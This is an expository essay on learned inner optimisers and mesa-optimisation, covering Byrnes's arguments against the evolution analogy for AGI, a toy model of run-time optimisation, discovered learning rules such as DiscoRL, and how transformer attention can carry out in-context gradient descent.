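# Learned inner optimisers: broad world knowledge and learning new tasks within a single run

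## The question and the terms it uses

Engineers create modern AI systems through an automatic search. They write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well at some task. Usually all the learning happens during this search, and the finished network only applies what it learned. But a finished network can also get better at something while people are using it, by a learning method that no engineer wrote. Since at least 2021, AI safety researchers have argued about a strong version of this, in which a single trained model already knows a great deal about the world when it starts work and then, without further training, masters material that is new to it.

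Suppose a model with a good grasp of ordinary science is given a textbook on a subject that appeared nowhere in its training. After an hour of work, without being retrained, it can do the exercises and apply the new methods to a problem the book doesn't cover. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, described nearly this case, including the textbook and the hour, and thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a system. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) has room for about 300 pages, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, so it is much easier to fit a textbook into the model's input than to determine what the model can do with it.

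### Networks, training and runs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Outer training is the process that sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method runs the network on an example, scores the output using a measure the engineers chose, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

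While the network processes an input, it computes temporary numbers called activations. These depend on both the input and the weights, and they are discarded when it finishes. So if a model with fixed weights learns something new, it can store that only in its activations or in text that it writes and reads back.

Current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the activations for one token can draw on the activations for the tokens before it. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI language model that was the focus of much of the early argument, had 96 layers. A forward pass runs through the stack once, from the first layer to the last, and ends with a prediction of the next token. To write a paragraph, the model makes one pass per token and adds each new token to the text it reads on the next pass. It stores activations from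 earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them on every pass.

The context window is the text or other input, including the model's own output, that the model can take into account at one time. A run is one continuous use of a trained model, from its first input to the point where its working state disappears. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting reward, call a run an episode. For a chatbot, a run is roughly one conversation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), a researcher's essay, points out that if a user explains a topic to a language model, the model does not remember the explanation in a second conversation unless it wrote notes for itself. The second conversation is still a new run, with the notes as part of its input, and the model has to make sense of them again.

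The split between weights and activations gives two further terms. In-weights knowledge is whatever a model can use without finding it in the context window. In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from what is in the window while the weights stay fixed, as when a model sees a few worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and then solves the next one. In both cases, saying that a model knows something means only that the model can use it. The same essay calls the boundary between these two kinds of learning artificial. Animals also have several learning systems, but theirs overlap in time, with changes at the synapses, the connections between nerve cells, lasting anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. A standard language model has a sharp boundary between what it learned before the run and what it learns during the run, which makes the question well defined in the textbook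 case.

### Inner learners and mesa-optimisers

An inner learner here is a trained model that gets better at something during a run without help from outer training. A related term, mesa-optimiser, is older and better known. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the network is a mesa-optimiser and outer training is the base optimiser. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for below and is meant as the opposite of "meta". The term mesa-optimiser refers to the whole network, not to a smaller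 agent inside it.

The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers also run no search of their own. Hubinger and colleagues drew the same distinction among living things. In their account, plants carry out routines that evolution selected, whereas human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which need not match the genetic fitness that evolution selected for.

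A model can be a mesa-optimiser without being an inner learner, and vice versa. A network that plans routes through mazes by comparing possible paths against a goal is a mesa-optimiser, but it is not an inner learner if it carries nothing over from one maze to the next. A network that counts how often each symbol has appeared in a sequence and adjusts its predictions to match is an inner learner, because its predictions improve during the run. But it doesn't compare options and need not contain an objective.

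A model may well be both an inner learner and a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues found that the closest thing to a mesa-optimiser in existing research was in meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. They cited Wang and colleagues, who had trained a network that coped with very varied environments without retraining for each, and inferred that it must contain its own learning procedure. They also cited Duan and colleagues, who had used reinforcement learning to train a system that, they claimed, was itself doing reinforcement learning. Such behaviour is good evidence for an inner learner, because improvement during a run can be observed from outside. It is weaker evidence for a mesa-optimiser, which is defined by its internal structure. Whether an inner learner is also a mesa-optimiser matters for inner alignment, the problem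 of getting the objective inside a trained model to match the objective of its training.

### The evolution analogy

Byrnes was writing about a broader class of systems than mesa-optimisers, and he deliberately used the terms "outer" and "inner" algorithms where Hubinger and colleagues had used "base" and "mesa". He argued against a picture of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human competence, will come about. In that picture, evolution, a blind search, produced the human brain, and another automatic search, probably gradient descent, will produce an AGI in the same way. He listed three ingredients of the picture and argued only against the combination of all three.

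He called one ingredient "Outer + Inner". People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained model.

"Outer As Lead Designer" means that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the engineers look at the result without understanding how it works. For example, a trained network might contain reinforcement learning and a search through a tree of possible moves without its makers knowing that either was there.

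The last is "Inner As AGI", in which the trained model is the intelligent system by itself, and the outer algorithm need not be running when someone asks the model a question. By analogy, evolution is the outer algorithm that produced people, and a person can think through a hard question without any further natural selection.

Byrnes was happy to accept any future that contained only two of these. Without the lead designer, the process is a familiar engineering practice, in which an automatic search tunes a few settings (such as the number of layers or the size of each training step) inside a learning algorithm that humans wrote and can read. If "Inner As AGI" is removed instead, the system's programmed learning rule never switches off. He thought this second outcome likely, and he much preferred a biological comparison for it in which the genome corresponds to the source code, learning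 within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks to the trained model. The engineers who write the code take the place of evolution, which has no counterpart inside that system.

"Inner As AGI" is the most important ingredient in the textbook case. If the engineers' training procedure keeps editing the model throughout the hour, the model's progress is just more training, and nobody doubts that training can instil new knowledge. The case is puzzling only if the model has to make progress without that editing.

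### Five cases

According to Byrnes, anyone would require an AGI, among other things, to use raw input to build and extend a common-sense model of the world, in which concepts build on other concepts in a growing web. He then asked which algorithm has this capability and where its initial knowledge comes from. The answers give five cases.

| Case | Knowledge at the start of a run | What extends the knowledge in use |
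|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever learning has built up so far | The outer algorithm, which keeps editing the inner one |
| 2 | None | The inner algorithm alone |
| 3 | A store carried over from the previous version of the inner algorithm | The inner algorithm alone |
| 4 | A store that humans built directly | The inner algorithm alone |
| 5 | A store that outer training built | The inner algorithm alone |

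In Case 1, the system's learning rule never switches off. Byrnes meant something stricter than a product that receives regular updates. Suppose someone asks the system a question and it works from time 0 to time 10 before answering. In Case 1, its thinking between 5 and 10 requires what it learned between 0 and 5 through changes made by the outer algorithm. The system therefore uses the same process to reconcile two conflicting ideas during training and to reconcile them when answering a user's question. In Case 5, outer training does this before the run, and the model's own, different method does it during the run.

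In Case 2, the inner algorithm starts with no knowledge and runs until it is competent, and only after that does the outer algorithm edit and restart it. Byrnes guessed that one such run would take at least weeks or months. Case 3 avoids relearning everything by passing each version's accumulated knowledge to the next, and in Case 4 people write in the initial knowledge. Both require humans to design the structure that holds the knowledge. That structure is a large part of how the whole system works, so the outer algorithm doesn't do most of the design in either case.

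Humans can fall under either case, depending on what counts as the outer and inner algorithms. If evolution is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one, humans are in Case 2. If the brain's inborn learning rule is the outer algorithm and a person's acquired ideas and habits are the inner one, humans are in Case 1.

The placement in Case 2 depends on a claim about how much people know at birth. Byrnes noted that the entire human genome holds less than one gigabyte, only a fraction of which could encode knowledge, while the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, has more than 100 trillion synapses. That is less than one bit of genome for every 12,000 synapses. He concluded that people acquire all, or almost all, of their web of knowledge within their lifetime. The genome contributes a learning algorithm and some biases towards certain kinds of pattern, much as the design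 of an image-recognition network makes some visual patterns easier to learn without containing any of them.

A reader pointed out to Byrnes that a count of synapses does not measure stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. Byrnes accepted the correction but held that "almost all" was still right even on very conservative assumptions. That seems fair, but a ratio of gigabytes to synapses cannot support his claim elsewhere in the essay that humans and other animals begin life with instincts and abilities but literally no knowledge, in the sense of connected concepts that support prediction and planning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds that language models are blank slates in ways that humans are not, according to the summary of a 2026 interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The more a newborn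 brain already contains, the closer humans come to Case 5, which weakens Byrnes's statement that Case 5 has no precedent in nature.

The model with the textbook belongs in Case 5. Outer training has already given it ordinary science, whereas a Case 2 model starts from nothing. Unlike in Case 4, nobody wrote that science in by hand, and unlike in Case 1, nothing outside the model edits it during the hour. Byrnes agreed that such a model is possible in principle, since a snapshot of an adult brain, run forward in time, would be one. He doubted whether training would ever produce one, because a model that already knows the answers has less to gain from learning them, and because the search would have to solve the core problem of AGI a second time. He also said that the evolution analogy had its best chance in Case 5, and that he expected the most objections there.

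In describing Case 5, Byrnes assumes that a model like GPT-3 keeps its new knowledge in activations. A reader who commented on a draft of the essay saw no good reason why an inner algorithm should not eventually change weights too, as brains do, and expected outer training to shape the rule for doing so. Under Byrnes's definitions, the classification depends on where that rule came from. A language model is in Case 1 if programmers designed and added the procedure that updates its weights, but it still meets the conditions of Case 5 if the search discovered the rule and the programmers do not understand it. Test-time training, which means changing some of a model's weights during a run by a rule that is part of the system, can therefore fall under either case.

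### Three tests

The textbook case combines several abilities. A system may have only some of them, so it helps to ask about each one separately.

An inner learner may lack broad knowledge. For example, a network trained on thousands of mazes may learn a new maze within minutes but have no knowledge of anything else. Such a network provides little evidence about Case 5, where the model has to apply a general understanding of the world to new material.

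A model can appear to learn a new task within a run without doing so. If the subject was in its training data, a correct answer may come straight from the weights. If the book it was given states the answer outright, the model may only have found the sentence. A convincing test therefore needs material that is really new and questions that can't be answered by copying. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways to conceive of the world and act in it.

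In open-ended learning, a system keeps building on what it has learned, using new concepts as the basis for further ones, with no fixed stopping point in sight. In mathematics, for example, chapter eight of a textbook makes sense only to someone who has absorbed chapters one to seven, and a researcher then adds a chapter nine. This requires much more than learning one new task, and success on a single task does not establish it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that current language models are weakest in this area, which it calls cumulative learning, but allows that a model might reach new insights in a field without learning it efficiently.

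Byrnes's 2021 essay applied these ideas to GPT-3. He fully accepted that it had broad starting knowledge, since outer training had built a model that understood a good deal about the world. He credited it with part of the ability to learn within a run, since it could do "some amount of figuring things out". In the discussion below the essay, some readers thought it deserved more credit. One observed that GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, which looks like learning in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that when GPT-3 answers after studying a few examples, its processing of those examples is crucial to the answer. Byrnes did not dispute this behaviour, but he denied that GPT-3 could extend its knowledge open-endedly without further training on the new information, if only because its context window was finite.

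Context windows have grown enormously since GPT-3, and Byrnes's 2026 essay updates the example of learning from a textbook for current models. He imagines putting a giant textbook on a whole new field of science, wildly different from anything in the training data, into a model's context window without changing its weights. He asks whether the model can understand the field, criticise it and add to it, and is confident that it cannot. He presents this as a disagreement with Amodei, who, as Byrnes reads him, considers it at least possible that longer contexts alone will be enough.

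## How an automatic search could arrive at a learning algorithm

Outer training scores a network only on its outputs, so a network that works out an answer during the run gets the same score as one that already had that answer in its weights. A learning algorithm will therefore appear inside a network only if it improves the outputs and gradient descent can reach it through small changes to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues analysed these two conditions for mesa-optimisers, and much of their analysis also applies to inner learners.

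### Work before the run and work during it

A few simple rules give perfect play at noughts and crosses. Outer training can put those rules into the weights, and a search during the game would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to be enough. In 2019, the best chess programs combined learned judgements about positions with a hand-written tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that year that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something similar. A search during the game only has to find a good move in the current position, so it does not need rules of thumb that work in every position.

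A small mathematical model measures optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing what to do). Ten bits therefore pick out one policy from 1,024. Reaching a given standard of performance takes a minimum number of halvings, which can happen during outer training or during the run.

Suppose the environment has N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Outer training has P bits to spend in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends f(x) of them on producing a model that can do x bits of optimisation for itself in each run. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's ready-made responses, and training has to spread them across all N instances. The model can direct its own x bits entirely at the instance in front of it. The total for each instance is

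(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total as large as possible, without spending more than P.

Hubinger and colleagues left f unspecified. For illustration, let P be 100 and f(x) be x², so each extra bit of ability at run time uses more of P than the one before.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on it | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if x were 0 |
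|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

One extra bit at run time helps in all N instances, so it is equivalent to N bits of tuning. At the margin, adding that bit uses 2x bits of the budget, where x is the number of run-time bits. Training should therefore add run-time ability until 2x equals N, so the best x is N/2. At N = 20 this uses the whole budget, and x stays at 10 for any larger N. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone would provide a tenth of a bit for each, while a model that optimises at run time would still have 10.

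The middle row is closest to the textbook case, in which a model needs both prepared knowledge and the ability to work things out. The two can coexist in this model, although they compete for one training budget. Whether the training tasks would reward both is a separate question.

### What the toy model leaves out

Real instances rarely need completely different policies. English grammar helps with every English document, so training doesn't have to divide its work on grammar among them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that this makes N vague, since an environment's broad features can be constant while its details are random. They proposed considering how much variety there is at one level while holding the others fixed. For a language model, N would then be small for grammar and enormous for the contents of particular documents. On this reading, their model predicts that training will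 build in knowledge of grammar and leave the contents to be worked out at run time.

The formula also assumes that f does not depend on N, on the grounds that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever a system applies it. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that this is only roughly true. The formula also ignores how much computation the model uses during the run. If training penalises slow models, preparing rules of thumb in advance becomes better. Hubinger and colleagues even conjectured, speculatively, that the smallest logical circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

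A more serious omission is the path that training has to take. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can miss an excellent algorithm if everything nearby performs badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue reachability, and they noted that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. Suppose, again for illustration, that any run-time work first requires 40 bits of machinery, so that f(x) is 40 + x² whenever x is above zero. The best choice is then no run-time work with 12 instances, but 6.5 bits of it with 13. A small increase in the variety of the training tasks could therefore change the best solution abruptly, and gradient descent might still fail to find it, because the first 40 bits don't improve performance by themselves.

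x measures search, not learning, so a maze planner that carries nothing over to the next maze could still have a large x. The argument also applies to learning because the reason for working at run time is the same. Outer training can't tune a model's responses to a textbook that nobody has written yet, so the model can only learn from that book during the run. But the formula doesn't measure how much of what it learns a model could retain or build on.

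Outer training may also arrive at a learning algorithm because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method can be much shorter than a list of answers. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a long maze, where a program for solving any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in this one. Training that strongly favoured short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze. Evolution was under heavy pressure of this kind because it selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

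Memory helps too, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a long calculation. A network trained on data from people may also need to model their reasoning to predict what they will do. If it learns to predict how people search for solutions, it could use the same machinery for its own searches. This suggestion matters for language models, which train mostly on human writing, but Hubinger and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis, without an experiment to support it.

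### Why people might design the learner instead

Even if a learning algorithm would be useful to a network, engineers might do better to write it themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes contrasts learning algorithms with image classifiers. An image classifier takes little compute to run, so a search can test it millions of times, and it is very complicated because it has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Together, these properties make it ideal for automatic design. Byrnes considers learning algorithms the reverse, because they may run for weeks on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again. He also points out that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without running anything like evolution over possible aircraft.

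One commenter replied that machine learning is unlike aircraft design because it already depends on massive automatic search, and that trained models had improved enormously while the outer algorithms changed very little. Byrnes accepted that his historical comparisons had limits, but added that people had made important changes to the outer algorithms, such as inventing transformers. His more specific objections are harder to settle by analogy.

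### Solving the problem twice

Byrnes considered building new understanding the core problem of AGI. He therefore thought Case 5 requires two solutions to it, one that engineers write for outer training and another that the search has to find for use within the run.

Byrnes's example was a pair of claims from economics. Demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a higher minimum wage should reduce employment, yet many studies find no such effect. Gradient descent has to reconcile the two claims if they come up in training, and the inner learner has to do it if they come up afterwards. Byrnes expected that programmers would succeed with the outer algorithm but have trouble with the inner one, and that they would then keep the outer algorithm running while people used the system. He doubted that GPT-3's successors would become AGI, but he expected that if they did, it would be because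 their weights kept changing.

Rohin Shah replied in the thread that two learning methods already coexist in GPT-3. Engineers wrote the first, gradient descent. It produced the second, an ability to learn from a few examples in the input, which nobody had programmed. He saw the same arrangement in people. Whatever low-level rule changes the brain's synapses creates an ability to learn from language, which people then use to learn much faster. He asked how current algorithms would come to learn from as little data as humans do without something similar.

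Byrnes replied that a person's capacity to learn from language never runs on its own, because it works by changing synapses according to a rule that the genome supplies. Shah thought this described learning at the wrong level, like insisting that a program only changes values in memory according to the chip's instructions. He thought that people who set up courses and practice exercises have moved on to a different kind of learning, regardless of what happens in their synapses.

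Shah's argument weakens the objection. Engineers need not develop the second solution separately, because outer training may find it whenever it improves the score. The second solution is also useful if it learns from less data than gradient descent does. But GPT-3's ability to pick up a pattern from examples falls far short of a full solution to the problem Byrnes had in mind, and a search that finds this limited ability will not necessarily find a full solution.

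Keeping two stores of knowledge would also be awkward. One commenter, who sided with Byrnes, imagined a system that learns English in training and French afterwards, and so implements the two languages in completely different ways. If it later reads a correction to a fact in its weights, does the old fact stay there? Someone replied that the result might be strange but was still plausible, with general reasoning mostly in the weights and many particular facts in a separate memory. Adults, after all, seem to learn languages by a different process from children. On one theory, sleep moves the day's experience into the synapses, which would mean that learning within a day relies less on changing them.

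Shah proposed framing the disagreement as whether it is possible to build a reasonably efficient AGI that doesn't change its own weights after training. He allowed that constantly updating the weights might be the most efficient option, but he would have been surprised by a difference of many orders of magnitude. Byrnes agreed that this was the crux but wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective", because he thought a system with fixed weights would be unable to do some things at all.

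### How many bits a search can supply

To design something complicated, a search needs a lot of information about which designs work. Byrnes argued that a search over learning algorithms gets very little, because testing each candidate means letting it learn. If one run takes months, the search might gain only dozens of bits on any timescale that engineers would accept, enough to tune a few settings in an algorithm written by people. He contrasted this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, whose training drew on many gigabytes of experience. That training produced a player, but people had written the learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings.

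A commenter accused him of ignoring research on automatic discovery. The commenter cited AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and copies and varies the successful ones. They also cited Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose evolutionary search they said had invented temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects an earlier prediction of reward by comparing it with a later one.

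Byrnes examined a search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that produced a loss function, a formula that measures an agent's error. By his count, the formula contained at most 104 bits of information. To use it, he would have to write many thousands of lines of ordinary code for storing experience, choosing actions and running gradient descent, based on what people already know about reinforcement learning. A space of 2^104 formulas is a tiny part of the space of all algorithms, and the researchers had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include existing methods. He was therefore not surprised that the search found one of them, and he noted that the researchers could write down the result and explain why it made sense.

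That answer works well for Co-Reyes and colleagues. It also works for population-based training, because people write the learning algorithm that each agent uses. AutoML-Zero is a harder case for Byrnes because its search began with much simpler parts, and his reply did not work through it.

The objection also depends on how long a run lasts. It is strong against a search that has to train a whole system before it gets one score. Ordinary language model training is different because gradient descent gets an error signal for every token the model predicts. It can therefore give an enormous amount of guidance towards a learning method that improves predictions within a few pages, but much less towards one that helps only after an hour with a textbook, unless the training also scores the steps along the way. The shortage of bits is therefore weak evidence against simple learning from context,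 and considerably stronger evidence against a mature inner learner whose benefits appear only over long runs.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a 2023 essay, gives an economic reason for the same distinction. It argues that the best known way to use a computing budget is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Developers can use small models to tune the training process before the large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The argument supports Byrnes's doubts about searching over whole training processes, but an inner learner could still develop inside the single large run.

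### Learning rules that a search has discovered since

DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in 2025, is the most important later evidence on the shortage of bits. It trains a neural network to serve as the learning rule for other networks. This rule network turns an agent's experience into targets, and the agent's weights then change to move its outputs towards them. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the resulting rule can match or surpass human-designed objectives on the game benchmarks Atari, Procgen and Crafter.

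*GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows DiscoRL's discovery procedure, reports that one version of DiscoRL reached its best rule after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or roughly 34.2 billion steps in total. A step is not the same as a bit, but this is far more feedback than a search would get from trying only a few dozen complete systems. The resulting rule is a network of weights rather than a short formula of the kind that Co-Reyes and colleagues could explain. In 2021, Byrnes wrote that he knew of no state-of-the-art result from meta-learning that went beyond adjusting a human-designed algorithm, and DiscoRL comes much closer to being such a result.

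People still designed much of the system around the rule. GREMLIN uses a standard optimiser called Adam to apply the changes, and its designers fixed the mixture at 86 stored sequences of experience for every 10 new ones. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a discovered rule for repeated two-player games. The rule is a small network that changes the weights of a second network after each match, while its own weights stay fixed in use. Its designers wanted the rule to treat the two available actions alike, so they apply it once normally and once with the labels swapped, then average the outputs, which meant the search did not have to discover that symmetry. Byrnes could fairly say that such systems still depend on human knowledge of how learning should work, even though a search now supplies much more than a handful of settings.

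These discovered rules also start without the broad knowledge that Case 5 requires. To evaluate a rule, *GREMLIN* freezes it and trains fresh agents for 4 million interactions each. This resembles Case 2, where the learner starts with nothing, though on a far smaller scale than a human lifetime. DiscoRL therefore weakens the claim that a search can't find a good learning rule, but it provides little evidence about whether one search can produce both the rule and broad world knowledge.

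Automatic discovery can also stay close to what Byrnes described. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in which an AI system tries to improve machine learning algorithms, and it includes instructions that an automatic process refined for that system. One set concerns an existing program for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that people designed. It recommends changes that any engineer could understand, starting with the size of the network, as the most reliable improvement, and then tuning the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

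Some critics of Byrnes's essay had always expected the search to take a lot of computation. Because meta-learning had progressed so little before 2021, one commenter raised the estimate for a fully automatic route to AGI from about 10^28 operations to about 10^33, a hundred thousand times as many, but did not rule it out. DiscoRL is a reason to lower such an estimate somewhat, though its success on video games doesn't show by how much.

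### The cost of running a learned algorithm

Even a successful search might find a learner that is too slow to use. Byrnes noted that two trained networks of the same design, one for English text and one for images, carry out almost the same sequence of low-level operations on different numbers, whereas a program that sorts a list and a program that breaks a signal into frequencies carry out very different operations. People wrote those two programs separately, and a compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for a chip, made each one run efficiently. Nobody writes and compiles a separate program for the algorithm inside a trained network, because that algorithm is unknown.

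An outer search can in principle find any algorithm that a sufficiently flexible network can express, but it has to build the algorithm from the operations the network provides, which are mostly matrix multiplications. If the algorithm needs a memory whose entries it can look up directly, the search may build an imitation out of multiplications instead of using the chip's real memory. Byrnes imagined a superintelligent compiler that could recognise the imitation, replace it with real memory and make the system run a billion times faster. He expected an automatically discovered AGI to be many orders of magnitude less efficient than it could be, in addition to the computation needed to find it. He was confident partly because he believed that an AGI, like the brain, needs several modules that do different kinds of calculation, and that no single set of operations would suit them all.

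A commenter thought the overhead would be far below tenfold for nearly any algorithm people care about. Engineers can choose a network design that suits the most efficient hardware they can build, then train the network to use the operations that run well on it. If two algorithms cost about the same, hardware that always runs both side by side wastes only about half its effort, a twofold overhead. The commenter expected a cleverer common design to keep the overhead low as more algorithms were added, but the twofold bound for two algorithms does not establish a tenfold bound for all of them. Byrnes's billionfold figure was also an illustration, and neither he nor the commenter had measured anything.

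Byrnes answered with the example of the LSTM, an older recurrent network that passes a working state from one step to the next. Tree search requires a system to play out an imaginary game, keep track of its place, go back and update its judgements. Learning from replayed experience requires a large store of past games. An LSTM could do either in principle, but he thought it would be like using one computer to simulate another very slowly. He agreed that researchers could investigate how badly it would struggle. He anticipated the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM for this, and replied that people would design the better networks, as they always had.

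That reply concedes part of the objection. If people can design a network whose basic operations suit learning, training can discover a learning method inside it without a large penalty. In Byrnes's own example, the update rule of one type of Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from part of it, is equivalent to the attention operation that transformers use to draw on earlier tokens. A learner that relied on this kind of recall would therefore run efficiently on a transformer. Giving the system an external memory that it can read and write, as Shah suggested, would also remove the need to imitate one with matrix multiplications. The penalty would then apply only to anything else the learner needed that its designers had not provided.

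## How a network with fixed weights learns from its input

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and focused on few-shot prompting. A user puts a few solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, before an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 usually did better with more examples. The paper described this process as an inner loop within each sequence, with training as the outer loop. It left open whether the model learns a task from scratch in the inner loop or recognises one from training.

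*Gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers*, a critical essay on later attempts to explain few-shot learning, points out that the GPT-3 paper offered benchmark scores as evidence of the ability but gave no mechanism. Researchers have since proposed several, which lead to different expectations for the textbook case, where the material is unlike anything in training.

### Copying what followed last time

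All of these mechanisms rely on attention. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Standard attention then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head adds up the values in those proportions and passes the result on.

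An induction head is a circuit that uses two such heads in different layers. Suppose an unpublished novel has a character named Tamsin Orrell, and each of her names is a single token. In an early layer, a head at "Orrell" copies information from the token just before it, so the activations there record that the previous token was "Tamsin". When "Tamsin" appears again some pages later, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches any position with that record. It finds "Orrell" and copies it as the likely next token. The circuit works even for names that did not appear in the network's training data, because it only has to match and copy them.

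*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of an induction head. It finds the past inputs most similar to the current one, even if none matches exactly, and outputs a mixture of whatever followed them, with more weight on the closer matches. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning improves at about the point in training when induction heads appear. In shallow networks, induction heads account for the improvement. The evidence for deep networks was more indirect, because many other things change in a large model at the same time.

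### How attention can carry out gradient descent

An induction head can only return items it has found in the input, or a blend of them. To fit a rule, a network has to combine several examples arithmetically, and attention can do that too.

Take two solved examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and ask what goes with 3. Assume that the output is some number w times the input. Gradient descent can find w by starting from 0 and reducing the loss, here half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

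w = 0 − 0.1 × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 1.0

so the prediction for 3 is 3.0. The right answer is 6, and the first step has covered half the distance.

Now give the same numbers to linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The query is 3, the keys are the two inputs and the values are the two outputs. Multiplying each value by its score, adding up and scaling by 0.1 gives

0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0

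The results agree because both procedures multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into w, then multiplies w by the query. Attention multiplies each example by the query and then adds the results, so it never computes w.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed how to set the weights of a linear attention layer so that this holds for inputs and outputs of any size. (The paper averages the loss over the examples, so the step size here would be 0.2 in its notation.) The construction also covers further steps, although the network stores no w to improve. Each layer subtracts from every example the part that the fit so far explains, and the next layer works on the remainder.

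| Layers so far | What remains of the outputs 2 and 4 | Equivalent w | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The second layer, for instance, adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6), or 1.5, to the first prediction. Every further layer halves the remaining error, so w approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 6. An induction head could not predict 6 from these examples, because it outputs a weighted average of 2 and 4, which cannot exceed 4.

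The construction extends beyond straight lines through the origin to curves. Between its attention layers, a transformer has layers that process each token separately, and these can turn the raw input into more useful features. Attention then fits a linear rule to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this with sine waves.

### What training finds in small models

Suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem had ten solved examples and a different hidden rule, drawn at random, so memorising answers would not have helped.

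After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two did just as well. The trained layer and gradient descent also both became much worse when the test inputs were larger than those in training, because the step size suited only the training range.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++ matched these networks much more closely. Plain gradient descent is slow when the data vary far more in some directions than in others, and GD++ reduces this imbalance by also transforming the inputs. The match was weaker for networks with standard softmax attention.

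*Gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers* accepts the single-layer result but doubts the rest. It objects that "almost the same" is not the same, and that GD++ gave the researchers extra numbers to adjust until the fit looked good. A five-layer network had ten such numbers, a step size and a correction for each layer. That is far fewer than the network's own weights, so the close fit still counts as evidence.

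The essay also plays down the single-layer result, on the grounds that one step of gradient descent on a linear model amounts to one matrix multiplication. The layer does multiply the query by one matrix, but it computes that matrix from the examples in the input, which is what makes this learning.

A stronger objection is that these networks trained only on regression problems, so their skill at regression is less surprising. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues answered that objection in their later paper by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers, produced by multiplying the previous list by a hidden matrix and adding some noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, which the network had to infer from the items it had seen so far.

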